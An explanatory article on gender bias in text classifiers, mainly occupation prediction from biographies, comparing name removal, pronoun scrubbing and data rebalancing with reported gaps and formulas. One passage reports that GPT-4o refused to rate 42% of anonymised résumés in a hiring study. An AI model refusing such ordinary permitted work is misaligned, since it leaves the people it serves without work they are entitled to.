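# Reducing gender bias in classifiers by removing gender indicators or rebalancing the training data

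## How a classifier comes to depend on gender

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as a topic or an occupation. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the labels as often as possible. If most examples of one label concern women and most examples of another concern men, a pronoun or first name helps predict the label, and the trained classifier tends to use it. Its error rates then differ between women and men who have the same true label. Two simple remedies change only the training data. One deletes names and gendered words from the texts, and the other discards or repeats examples until as many concern women as men.

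Most of the evidence on both remedies comes from one task, predicting a person's occupation from a short online biography. Recruiters already browse candidates' websites to work out what the candidates do. If a classifier took over part of that job, its errors could cause people to miss out on interviews.

### The biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the dataset of the same name for this task. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupational title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, with professor the most common and rapper the rarest. They took each label from the biography's opening sentence, then removed that sentence from the classifier's input. In their example, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University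 and years of experience in patient support and diabetes education, and the correct label is "nurse". They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

Each subject's gender label comes from the pronouns in the biography. Because people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the pronouns as likely self-identification. This method has only two categories, which excludes non-binary people, and it cannot confirm that the subject wrote the biography. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, call the binary treatment of gender a major limitation of their own experiments on the same data.

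Studies also prepare the biographies differently, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the occupation, because they found that even people struggled to identify some occupations without that sentence. Their classifier reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for the one Orgad and colleagues trained without the first sentence.

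Researchers still use the dataset with newer models, mostly to test language models that are prompted without task-specific training. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports results for 16 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma3-4B, which chose the right occupation for 60.7% of biographies. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 scored 72.4% on a reduced version of the dataset. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but even smaller trained classifiers beat them at this task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with trained classifiers of the 2018–2019 generation on four other labelling tasks. The older designs matched or beat the prompted models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Companies therefore still have reason to run them,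 and findings about them remain relevant.

### Encoder and classification layer

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier. A bag-of-words model records only which words occur in a biography. A word-embedding model averages vectors of numbers that stand for the meanings of the words. Their third model, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order. Later studies mostly start from an encoder, the part of a model that turns a whole text into a vector. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the encoder from which most of the others here descend. They first trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the model predict them. This stage, which needs no labels, is pre-training. To obtain a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer that multiplies the encoder's vector $c$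 by a matrix $W$ with one row per label and turns the results into probabilities:

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{text}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc)_y$$

For 28 occupations and BERT's usual vector of 768 numbers, $W$ has 21,504 entries, while the encoder below it has 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning trains both parts together on the labelled examples, but a developer may instead freeze the encoder and train only the classification layer. A dependence on gender can therefore arise in the encoder's vectors, in the classification layer's weights, or in both.

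Fine-tuning has no special rule about gender. The training loss falls whenever the model gives the correct label a higher probability, whatever feature of the text makes that possible. Over 90% of the nurses in the dataset are women, as Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, point out, while women make up only 14.6% of the surgeons in its test portion. Suppose that the rest of a biography leaves "nurse" and "surgeon" equally likely, and that the pronoun is independent of the other words once the occupation is fixed. By Bayes' rule, "she" then multiplies the odds of nurse over surgeon by

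$$\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{surgeon})} > \frac{0.90}{0.146} \approx 6.2$$

and "he" shifts the odds towards surgeon by a factor of more than eight. On ambiguous biographies, a classifier that applies these ratios makes fewer errors than one that ignores the pronoun. Training for accuracy on such data therefore favours using gender.

### Measuring the difference between women and men

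The true positive rate (TPR) of an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier labels correctly. The TPR gap is the women's rate minus the men's:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male}, Y=y)$$

$Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted occupation, and $G$ is gender. A negative gap for surgeons means the classifier misses female surgeons more often than male ones.

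In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) called the absence of this gap "equal opportunity". They defined it for yes-or-no decisions with one favourable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. Studies of occupation prediction apply the condition to each label separately. A perfectly accurate classifier always meets it, but can fail demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favourable predictions in both groups even where the true rates differ.

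The false positive rate (FPR) gap covers the opposite mistake. For the label "nurse", it is the share of women who are not nurses but whom the classifier calls nurses, minus the same share for men:

$$\mathrm{FPR\ gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female}, Y\neq y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male}, Y\neq y)$$

If both gaps are zero, the classifier satisfies what Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that an FPR gap may be more tolerable than a TPR gap in a system that screens CVs, since a TPR gap means that the system passes over qualified candidates of one gender more often. FPR gaps are also far smaller, because the denominator includes everyone outside the occupation. The BERT classifier of Chen and colleagues had a typical FPR gap of 0.13 percentage points and a typical TPR gap of 7.5 points.

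With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, which researchers summarize in several ways. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute values. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) takes the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight, and also reports the largest gap. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also uses the root mean square, for a small Qwen2.5 model that chooses between two occupations at a time. Rare occupations can inflate all of these figures, since a few biographies can move a rate by many points.

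Another summary measure, the gap-imbalance correlation, relates each occupation's TPR gap to the percentage of women in it. With gender indicators (first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs") still in the text, De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.85 for the bag-of-words model, 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the recurrent network. Women did relatively worse in mostly male occupations, and men in mostly female ones. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern in a fine-tuned encoder, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), with a correlation of 0.76 and a summed gap of 2.39, or about 8.5 percentage points per occupation.

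The sum and the correlation can disagree because the correlation does not depend on the overall size of the gaps. If an intervention cut every gap to a tenth, the sum would fall by 90% and the correlation would not change. Large gaps that favoured women in some male-dominated occupations and men in others could produce a high sum and a correlation near zero. The sum better indicates how many people a classifier treats unequally, while the correlation shows whether the unequal treatment follows the existing imbalance. The correlation also varies with the percentages used to calculate it. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the training-set percentages with US labour statistics, the TPR correlation no longer tracked how easily gender could be read from the encoder's vectors.

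An overall average hides even more, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the tests of *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Llama-3.1 classified 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men correctly. The overall TPR gap was only 6 points, but the root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.5 points. The small test set may account for part of the larger figure.

Some studies report broader statistics, each a distance between probability distributions:

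| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Independence | The predictions for one gender with the predictions for everyone |
| Separation | The same, among people who share a true occupation |
| Sufficiency | The true occupations of one gender with those of everyone, among people who received the same prediction |

Separation generalises the TPR and FPR gaps, while independence does not take the true labels into account. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* also leaves out the true labels and measures the distance between the occupations predicted for women and those predicted for men. This distance was 22.3% for Gemma3-4B. It is not a TPR gap, because women and men in the data hold different jobs and even a classifier that made no errors would have a distance above zero.

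The make-up of the test set affects some of these measures more than others. Orgad and Belinkov tested the same RoBERTa classifier on the original test set and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The summed TPR gap barely changed, from 2.35 on the original set to 2.38 or 2.41 on the balanced versions, because each rate is calculated for one gender within one occupation. Precision, the share of people given a label who belong to it, depends on how common each gender is. Its correlation with the percentage of women went from 0.71 to −0.80 or −0.89, so a reader who saw only precision could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the test set.

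### How a gap compounds an imbalance

A TPR gap that follows the existing imbalance makes the imbalance worse among the people whom the classifier finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate this with surgeons. Their bag-of-words model correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, 146 would be women and 854 men, and the model would find about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Bayes' rule gives the share of women among the surgeons it finds:

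$$P(\text{female} \mid Y=\hat{Y}=\text{surgeon}) = \frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identifies. A recruiter who worked from the classifier's output would start with almost eight men for every woman, compared with fewer than six in the data.

The general result takes one more step. Write $\pi$ for a group's share of an occupation, $T$ for its true positive rate and $T'$ for the rate of the other group. The group's share among the correctly labelled is

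$$\pi \cdot \frac{T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)T'}$$

The denominator is the average of the two rates, weighted by the groups' shares. If $T$ is lower than $T'$, this average is above $T$, so the fraction is below one and the group's share shrinks. De-Arteaga and colleagues state the theorem for a group that starts below half, because only then does the shrinkage make an existing minority smaller. They argue that when past discrimination caused the imbalance, such a classifier compounds an injustice, which some political philosophers consider a form of indirect discrimination.

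The effect grows when the classifier is used repeatedly. If the surgeons found in one round became the whole pool for the next, and the rates at which it found women and men stayed constant, women would fall from 14.6% of the pool to about 4.4% in five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with their recurrent network, letting the gap between the rates grow with the imbalance, as it does across occupations in their data, and the smaller group kept shrinking. Real hiring has other inputs at every stage, so the simulation is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

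### Swapping the indicators

The cause of a TPR gap cannot be determined from the gap alone. A classifier might mislabel a female surgeon's biography because it contains "she", or because she describes a different specialism. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that measures computed only from predictions, true labels and group membership cannot distinguish between situations that differ in how the features, the group and the outcome depend on one another.

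To isolate the first possibility, De-Arteaga and colleagues changed only the gender indicators in the test biographies. They removed first names, swapped "he" with "she" and "Mr" with "Ms", and ran the same classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words model, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Some of these changes may come from removing the names rather than swapping the other indicators.

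The changes followed gender stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, it had first labelled 14.7% as "model". The most frequent such error was "teacher" for female pastors, at 8.5%, and "attorney" for male paralegals, at 7.1%.

This is direct evidence that the classifiers used the indicators, but the indicators explain only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and computed the TPR gap in two ways, first from the biographies as written and then by swapping the indicators within each biography. The root mean square was 7.47 points for the first and 1.46 for the second. The two gaps had opposite signs for a few occupations, including DJ and pastor. The swap changed pronouns and titles but not first names, so 1.46 probably understates the indicators' full effect.

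In a simpler, bag-of-words classifier, setting the weights for pronouns and titles to zero necessarily eliminated the swap gap. A true positive rate (TPR) gap remained for most occupations, and those words could not explain it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in the work that women and men describe. Some may come from proxies, which are words that are not gender indicators but are statistically related to gender. Hardt and colleagues had similarly argued that ignoring a protected attribute fails because it can often be predicted from other features.

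A developer can therefore change the training data in two ways. One is to remove signs of gender from the input, beginning with names and pronouns, so that the classifier has less evidence of gender. The other is to leave the signs in and weaken the statistical link between gender and label. If women are as common among the training set's surgeons as among its nurses, "she" is about equally likely under both labels, so the ratio for "she" is close to one and the pronoun no longer helps the classifier choose between nurse and surgeon.

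## Removing names from the training text

First names indicate gender less reliably than pronouns do, because many names are given to both women and men. First names also give information about ethnicity and age, and sometimes identify a particular person.

### What a name tells a classifier

Suppose that a name is related to occupation only through gender, and that it is $r$ times as common among women as among men. If women are 90% of nurses and 14.6% of surgeons, as in the earlier example, the name multiplies the odds of nurse over surgeon by

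$$\frac{0.90\,r + 0.10}{0.146\,r + 0.854}$$

A name that only women have gives a factor of about 6.2, the same as "she". A name nine times as common among women as among men gives 3.8, and one equally common in both groups gives 1. If the text also contains "she", the gender is already known, and under the same assumption the name adds nothing.

Real names are related to occupation in other ways too. *What's in a Name?* sorted the names in the biographies into twelve clusters according to their word vectors. Some clusters were mostly female or mostly male, and three were mostly non-white, including one that was mostly Asian. Such vectors also reflect age, nationality and religion. Language models treat names differently depending on how common they are and whether a prominent person has them, so a classifier might predict a famous surgeon's occupation from the name alone.

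A name can change a prediction when it is the only gender indicator left. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) inserted each of 470 first names into 270 biographies per occupation that contained no names or pronouns. They then asked four language models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters to identify the occupation, without training them on the task. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when the name was more feminine (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors less often (−0.55). It labelled one dietitian "personal trainer" under the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, and "dietitian" under Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie, although the biography mentions the subject's pregnancy.

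### Finding and replacing names

The names of the biographies' subjects are easy to find because each text originally opened with the subject's name. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name wherever it occurred. In their invented example, "Nancy has years of experience" became "has years of experience". They deleted the pronouns in the same step.

Other texts require a list of names or a named-entity recogniser, a program that uses context to mark the names of people, places and organisations. *TaCo* (2023), a study of methods for erasing gender from a model's vectors, checked every word of the biographies against a list of first names. A list alone can't distinguish names from ordinary words with the same spelling, such as Amber, Rose and Mark. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019), which gives these examples, used a recogniser to tell the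 two uses apart.

Name removal still misses some names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method, which swaps names and gendered words for those of the other gender, to the biographies. The method changed "Memory received her Bachelor" to "Memory received his Spinster", leaving the woman's first name, Memory, untouched. It covers the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US social security records. Such a list will tend to miss names that are rare in the United States, so name removal may work worst for people whose names also indicate a foreign background.

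Deleting a name can leave a sentence without a subject, but replacing it with another name avoids this. *TaCo* replaced every first name with "Sam", and *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) used "Camille". A shared name cannot help a classifier tell people apart, even if the encoder learned to associate it with one gender during pre-training. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* also changed all pronouns and titles to a single gender. It prepared an all-female and an all-male version to compare, because pre-training on ordinary text might make the choice of gender matter.

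Replacing every name with the same placeholder causes a different problem in texts about several people, because it hides which mentions refer to the same person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, numbered their placeholders instead. If a document mentions Barack Obama and later just Obama, the full name becomes "E1 E2" and the later mention "E2". The shared "E2" still links the two mentions, but the placeholders don't reveal the person's gender.

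A developer must also decide whether to remove names only from the training text or also from the text the classifier will later process. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed them from all the biographies, including those in the test set. Tokpo and Calders object to anonymised training data because real texts contain names, so the correlations between names and gender remain when someone uses the model. An encoder learns such correlations in pre-training, and fine-tuning on text without names provides little training signal to remove them.

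### A test on coreference resolution

The clearest test of name removal by itself comes from coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words or phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. A coreference system might have to decide whether "she" refers to a doctor or a patient. Researchers usually train these systems on OntoNotes, a large collection of texts in which annotators have marked the correct links. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" in OntoNotes are male, and that mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women.

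To measure the effect of this imbalance, they wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. One example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", which is paired with the same sentence using "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. Because most physicians in US labour statistics are men, the "he" version is called stereotypical and the "she" version anti-stereotypical. In sentences like these, called Type 1, working out whom the pronoun refers to requires some knowledge of the world. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The receptionist called the doctor and told him about a new patient", grammar alone is enough.

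The score on each version is F1, which combines the precision of the system's links with the share of the correct links it finds. A system that ignores gender should score the same on both versions. On average, the three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical sentences.

Their main remedy was gender-swapped augmentation. They copied the training texts, swapped the gendered words in the copy ("she" for "he", "mother" for "father") and trained on the original and the copy together. Each context then occurs equally often with male and female words, so the pronoun's gender is no longer a clue, and other clues are unchanged.

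Names complicate the swapping of gendered words, because "John went to his house" would become "John went to her house". Zhao and colleagues avoided this by first replacing names with placeholders. Another approach is to leave pronouns that refer to a named person unchanged, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can make the bias worse. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive, the copy repeats the link between "he" and "executive" instead of reversing it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names as well, pairing each female name with a male name that is about as common and about as strongly associated with one gender.

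Zhao and colleagues trained systems with placeholders but without swapping. In their neural system, the difference on Type 1 sentences fell from 26.6 points to about 22, and the difference on Type 2 sentences rose from 13.5 to 16.1. When they added swapping, the differences were 5.9 and 2.8 points. They did not try swapping without placeholders, so we can't tell from their results how much the placeholders contributed when the two were combined.

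Orgad and colleagues filled this gap in 2022 by training a RoBERTa-based system ten times on each version of OntoNotes. They combined the two sentence types into one test set. They also calculated a TPR gap for each occupation, here the share of stereotypical sentences that the system resolved correctly minus the share of anti-stereotypical ones that it did.

| Training data | Difference on WinoBias (F1 points) | Sum of TPR gaps | F1 on OntoNotes |
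|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.6 | 4.88 | 76.4 |
| Names removed | 7.3 | 4.87 | 76.5 |
| Gender-swapped copy added | 2.3 | 2.04 | 77.2 |
| Both changes | 2.4 | 2.01 | 77.2 |

Removing names alone did not reduce the difference, and its increase from 6.6 to 7.3 was not statistically significant. Swapping cut the difference by about two thirds and slightly improved performance on ordinary text. Adding name removal to swapping changed almost nothing, so name removal probably contributed little to the combined method's success.

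The likely explanation is that the training text still contained pronouns. WinoBias sentences contain two occupations and a pronoun but no names, so a system's score depends on what it has learned about pronouns and occupations. Removing names does not change how the training data pairs the two, including the surplus of men with job titles, whereas swapping balances the pairings. Orgad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

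It is also possible that a system without names relies more heavily on the remaining clues. After name removal, the gap-imbalance correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.71, a statistically significant change, and gender became slightly easier to read from the encoder's vectors. The larger Type 2 difference in the 2018 experiment is also consistent with this explanation. But the Type 1 difference shrank in that experiment, and the sum of the TPR gaps in the table hardly changed, so the evidence for harm is weak.

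Because WinoBias contains no names, it cannot be used to measure whether removing names from the training text makes a system less dependent on them. De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Stereotype and Skew* by replacing the occupations in the test sentences with Alice and Bob. The pronoun's gender then identifies the right person, so a good system should use it. The original BERT scored about 95 on Type 2 sentences, while two versions fine-tuned on anonymised OntoNotes scored between 89 and 92. The researchers suggest that training without names may have made the models worse at handling common names. However, they had no version fine-tuned with names for comparison, and both fine-tuned versions did better than the original on Type 1 sentences.

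No study appears to have run the equivalent experiment on biographies, removing the names and keeping the pronouns. The formula for "nurse" and "surgeon" suggests that the TPR gaps would change little, because the pronoun already gives the gender. Names could still matter through their links to ethnicity or to particular people.

### Using names in the training loss

*What's in a Name?* uses names during training to reduce bias, instead of hiding them. Its method adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier's confidence in the correct occupation varies with the person's name. The names stand in for gender and ethnicity, so developers don't need to know either, which is useful where the law restricts the use of such data. The trained classifier can run without names.

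The method represents person $i$ by a vector $n_i$, the average of the word vectors of the first and last name. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. For each occupation $c$, the method calculates the covariance between the two among the people in that occupation, and adds its average length to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$l_c = \mathbb{E}_{i:\,y_i=c}\big[(p_i-\mu_p^c)(n_i-\mu_n^c)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\lVert l_c\rVert$$

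Here $\mu_p^c$ and $\mu_n^c$ are the averages of $p_i$ and $n_i$ for the occupation, $|C|$ is the number of occupations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier is more confident about surgeons called John than about surgeons called Mary, $p_i$ varies with the name vector and the loss increases, so training pushes the classifier towards equal confidence. A second version sorts the names into clusters and penalises differences in average confidence between the clusters.

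The penalty helped only slightly on the biographies. Without it, a simple bag-of-words model from 2019 had a TPR gap (the root mean square across occupations) of 17.3 percentage points. The cluster version of the penalty gave the best result, reducing the gap to 16.5 points, but it also lowered the average true positive rate from 78.8% to 78.1%. Deleting first names and pronouns from the text, without the penalty, reduced the gap to 11.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the penalty to this deletion reduced the gap only to 10.7 points.

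The penalty worked much better on census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The covariance version cut the gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points, while the average true positive rate fell by only half a point. Conditions were favourable because the records list gender and race explicitly, and the researchers generated names to match, since the records contain none. The biography classifier had a vocabulary of more than 11,000 words and overfitted. With a stronger penalty, its gap was only 5 points on the training biographies, but this improvement did not carry over to new ones.

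### Removing names from a finished model's input

Many companies now use language models that they did not train and cannot retrain. They can still remove names from the text they submit, but unlike removing names from the training data, this does not change what the model has learned. If the model relies on names, any name left in the text can still affect its output.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, to rate job candidates from 1 to 10 based on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They submitted each résumé under 12 male and 12 female names, all with the surname Sato. The models slightly favoured women, and telling them to ignore name and gender made no significant difference.

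The researchers then used a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person. In the analysis comparing the two conditions, female names raised the score by 0.139 points when the name was visible, and removing the name reduced this advantage by 0.135. This reduction follows almost automatically from the design, because the female and male versions of a résumé differed only in the name and became identical without it. Scores still differed in about 17% of the identical pairs because the models' output varies slightly from run to run.

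The experiment therefore confirms that the name caused the difference in scores, but it does not show that removing names would lead to equal treatment of real applicants. Their résumés also differ in other gender-related words, which the filter leaves in. The filter caught every name, but this was easy because the name was always in a labelled field. The placeholder caused GPT-4o to refuse to rate 42% of the résumés without names, so the researchers had to leave the model out of that part of the analysis.

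## Removing pronouns and other gendered words

Scrubbing deletes a fixed list of gender indicators, usually first names, pronouns and titles, from every text. The reasoning is that a classifier cannot use information it never receives, an idea often called fairness through unawareness. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to blind orchestra auditions, in which musicians play behind a curtain. These auditions significantly improved gender diversity in orchestras, but the sound of a candidate's shoes could still reveal gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Scrubbing is comparable to the curtain alone, because it can leave other clues to gender in the text.

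### When scrubbing would be enough

Let $\tilde{X}$ be a scrubbed biography. Suppose that women and men in the same occupation $y$ write about themselves in the same way apart from the deleted words, so that every possible text $x$ is equally likely for both:

$$P(\tilde{X}=x \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y) = P(\tilde{X}=x \mid G=\text{male}, Y=y)$$

A classifier $f$ that receives only scrubbed text must then have the same TPR for both genders, because each rate adds up the probabilities of the texts that $f$ labels correctly:

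$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{female},y} = \sum_{x:\,f(x)=y} P(\tilde{X}=x \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y) = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{male},y}$$

The assumption is strong, because female and male surgeons would have to mention the same specialisms, employers and family details equally often. The argument also depends on scrubbing the text that the classifier labels, so it gives no guarantee for a classifier trained on scrubbed biographies and then used on ordinary ones.

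### Different lists under one name

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name and eleven other words: the eight forms of "he" and "she", from "him" to "herself", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". An invented biography shows the effect of this list and of a slightly longer one:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Elena trained in Madrid, where she was the first woman to run her clinic. Mrs Ruiz lives with her husband. |
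| First name and the eleven words deleted | trained in Madrid, where was the first woman to run clinic. Ruiz lives with husband. |
| "Husband" and "wife" deleted as well | trained in Madrid, where was the first woman to run clinic. Ruiz lives with. |

Neither list hides the subject's gender here, because "woman" is still in the text.

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) added pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, which Bolukbasi had used in earlier research. Orgad and colleagues describe a list that includes "husband" and "wife", but they found that "husband" was still the strongest sign of a female subject in their scrubbed biographies. It is therefore unclear which list they applied.

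Many researchers use the code that Microsoft released for the dataset instead of making their own list of words to remove. The code produces a scrubbed version of each biography, without the person's name and "obvious gender words". Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) report in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* that this version has underscores in place of the names and pronouns. In their own experiments, they used the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT's pre-training. It worked about as well as an underscore and better than the marker for an unknown word.

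A developer can change all gendered words to one gender instead of deleting them, as *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* did. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used this method on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency, changing the words to their female forms.

Results for "scrubbing" are therefore not interchangeable. If a TPR gap remains after the eleven words are deleted, the classifier may be relying on "husband" or "mother", which a longer list would remove. If accuracy falls with a long list, the loss may come from deleting words that the short list leaves in. The studies also use different baselines. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used scrubbed biographies for all its occupation classifiers, so its baseline already includes the treatment that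 other studies test.

### Accuracy and the TPR gap

Removing the eleven words on the list left the accuracy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' three classifiers roughly the same. The gap-imbalance correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag-of-words model, from 0.86 to 0.71 for word embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the recurrent network. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with the percentage of women accounted for 67–74% of the variation in TPR gaps before scrubbing and 50–55% afterwards.

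The gaps also shrank, but some occupations still had very large ones. Because the remaining gaps still tended to favour the majority gender, the classifiers would still worsen existing imbalances. De-Arteaga and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as an example of greater fairness with little loss in performance.

Panda and colleagues obtained a similar result with BERT in 2022. Masking the pronouns reduced the root mean square of the TPR gaps from 14.5 to 10.3 percentage points and the correlation from 0.82 to 0.72, averaged over five runs. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.9%.

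One of their control experiments makes the cause less certain. Masking 30% of all words at random gave a gap of 11.0 points, almost as low as masking the pronouns. This could mean that hiding any words makes a classifier less dependent on gender. But Panda and colleagues say they used the scrubbed version of the dataset, so the texts in this control may have contained no pronouns to begin with.

Prost and colleagues, who used a recurrent network and a longer list of words to remove, found a clearer loss of accuracy. The average size of the TPR gap fell from 9.1 to 7.0 points, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.4%, which is over 800 more errors on their test set of roughly 60,000 biographies.

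### Useful meaning lost with the words

The loss of accuracy in Prost and colleagues' experiment could have two causes. Gender helps to predict occupation in this dataset, so any method that hides it might produce more errors. Alternatively, deletion might remove other useful information and leave sentences that are harder to process.

To compare scrubbing with a method that keeps every word in place, Prost and colleagues changed the word vectors instead of the text. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to estimate a gender direction $b$, a vector of length one along which female and male words differ. They then removed this direction from a word's vector $w$ and restored the result to length one:

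$$w' = \frac{w - (w\cdot b)\,b}{\lVert w - (w\cdot b)\,b\rVert}$$

The usual version of this method removes gender only from neutral words such as "doctor" and leaves it in "she" and "he". The stronger version removes it from every word and also gives both words in each gendered pair the same vector. The network can then detect that a sentence has a pronoun, but not whether it is "she" or "he".

| Treatment | Accuracy | Average TPR gap (points) |
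|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 9.1 |
| Scrubbing | 80.4% | 7.0 |
| Gender removed from neutral words only | 80.7% | 11.9 |
| Gender removed from all words | 81.7% | 6.9 |

The stronger version reduced the gap as much as scrubbing did, with almost no loss of accuracy. This suggests that most of the accuracy lost in scrubbing was due to missing words and broken sentences rather than the loss of gender as a clue. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Prost and colleagues chose the network's settings for the original text and kept them for the other versions.

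The usual version made the gap larger. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their original vectors have small gender components that vary from word to word. This variation partly hides the clear signal from "she" or "he", so removing the variation made the subject's gender easier for the network to detect.

BERT may have lost less accuracy in Panda and colleagues' experiment because they replaced each hidden word with a marker. BERT had also processed such markers throughout pre-training, while Prost and colleagues' network had no comparable training on incomplete sentences.

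A longer list is likely to cost more, because many gendered words also describe a person's work. If a physician specialises in women's health, deleting "women" removes information about the specialism. Panda and colleagues tested a much broader method called D-Bias, which also masks words that often occur with the pronouns. It scores the link between a word $w$ and a group of pronouns $a$ by their normalised pointwise mutual information:

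$$\mathrm{nPMI}(w;a) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

Here $p(w,a)$ is the probability that the two occur together. The score is 0 if they occur together no more often than by chance, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. D-Bias masks every word whose score reaches a chosen threshold for either group of pronouns. On the biographies, it reduced the gap to 8.8 points, compared with 10.3 for masking pronouns alone, but accuracy fell to 84.4%. The words most closely linked to men included "software" and "computers", which are also good evidence that someone is a software engineer.

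### Pronouns that return after training

A developer might scrub the training data and then use the classifier on ordinary text. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined this case with their recurrent network, which assigns an attention weight $\alpha_t$ to each word. The weights add up to one, and the network represents the biography as the weighted sum of its word-level vectors $h_t$:

$$x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

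They trained one network on ordinary biographies and another on scrubbed ones, then gave both the same biographies with the pronouns included. The second network put much more weight on "she" than the first did, even though the word was never in its training data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which come from a separate model trained on a large amount of web text. In that text, "she" appears in similar contexts to other female words, so its vector resembles theirs. A network trained on scrubbed biographies can still learn to use words such as "women" and "husband" as evidence. When it later receives "she", it responds as it would to those words, but the signal is stronger than any it received in training.

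The problem arises when a model starts with information about how words are related, as nearly all modern text classifiers do. A bag-of-words model would not have it, because it learns a separate weight for each word and has none for a word missing from its training data.

A large attention weight does not prove that the predicted occupation changed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not report TPR gaps for this combination of training and test data. Still, the result is a good reason to apply the same scrubbing list to every text the classifier receives in use. Even then, gendered words missing from the list of eleven would remain, such as "Miss", which could have the same effect as "she".

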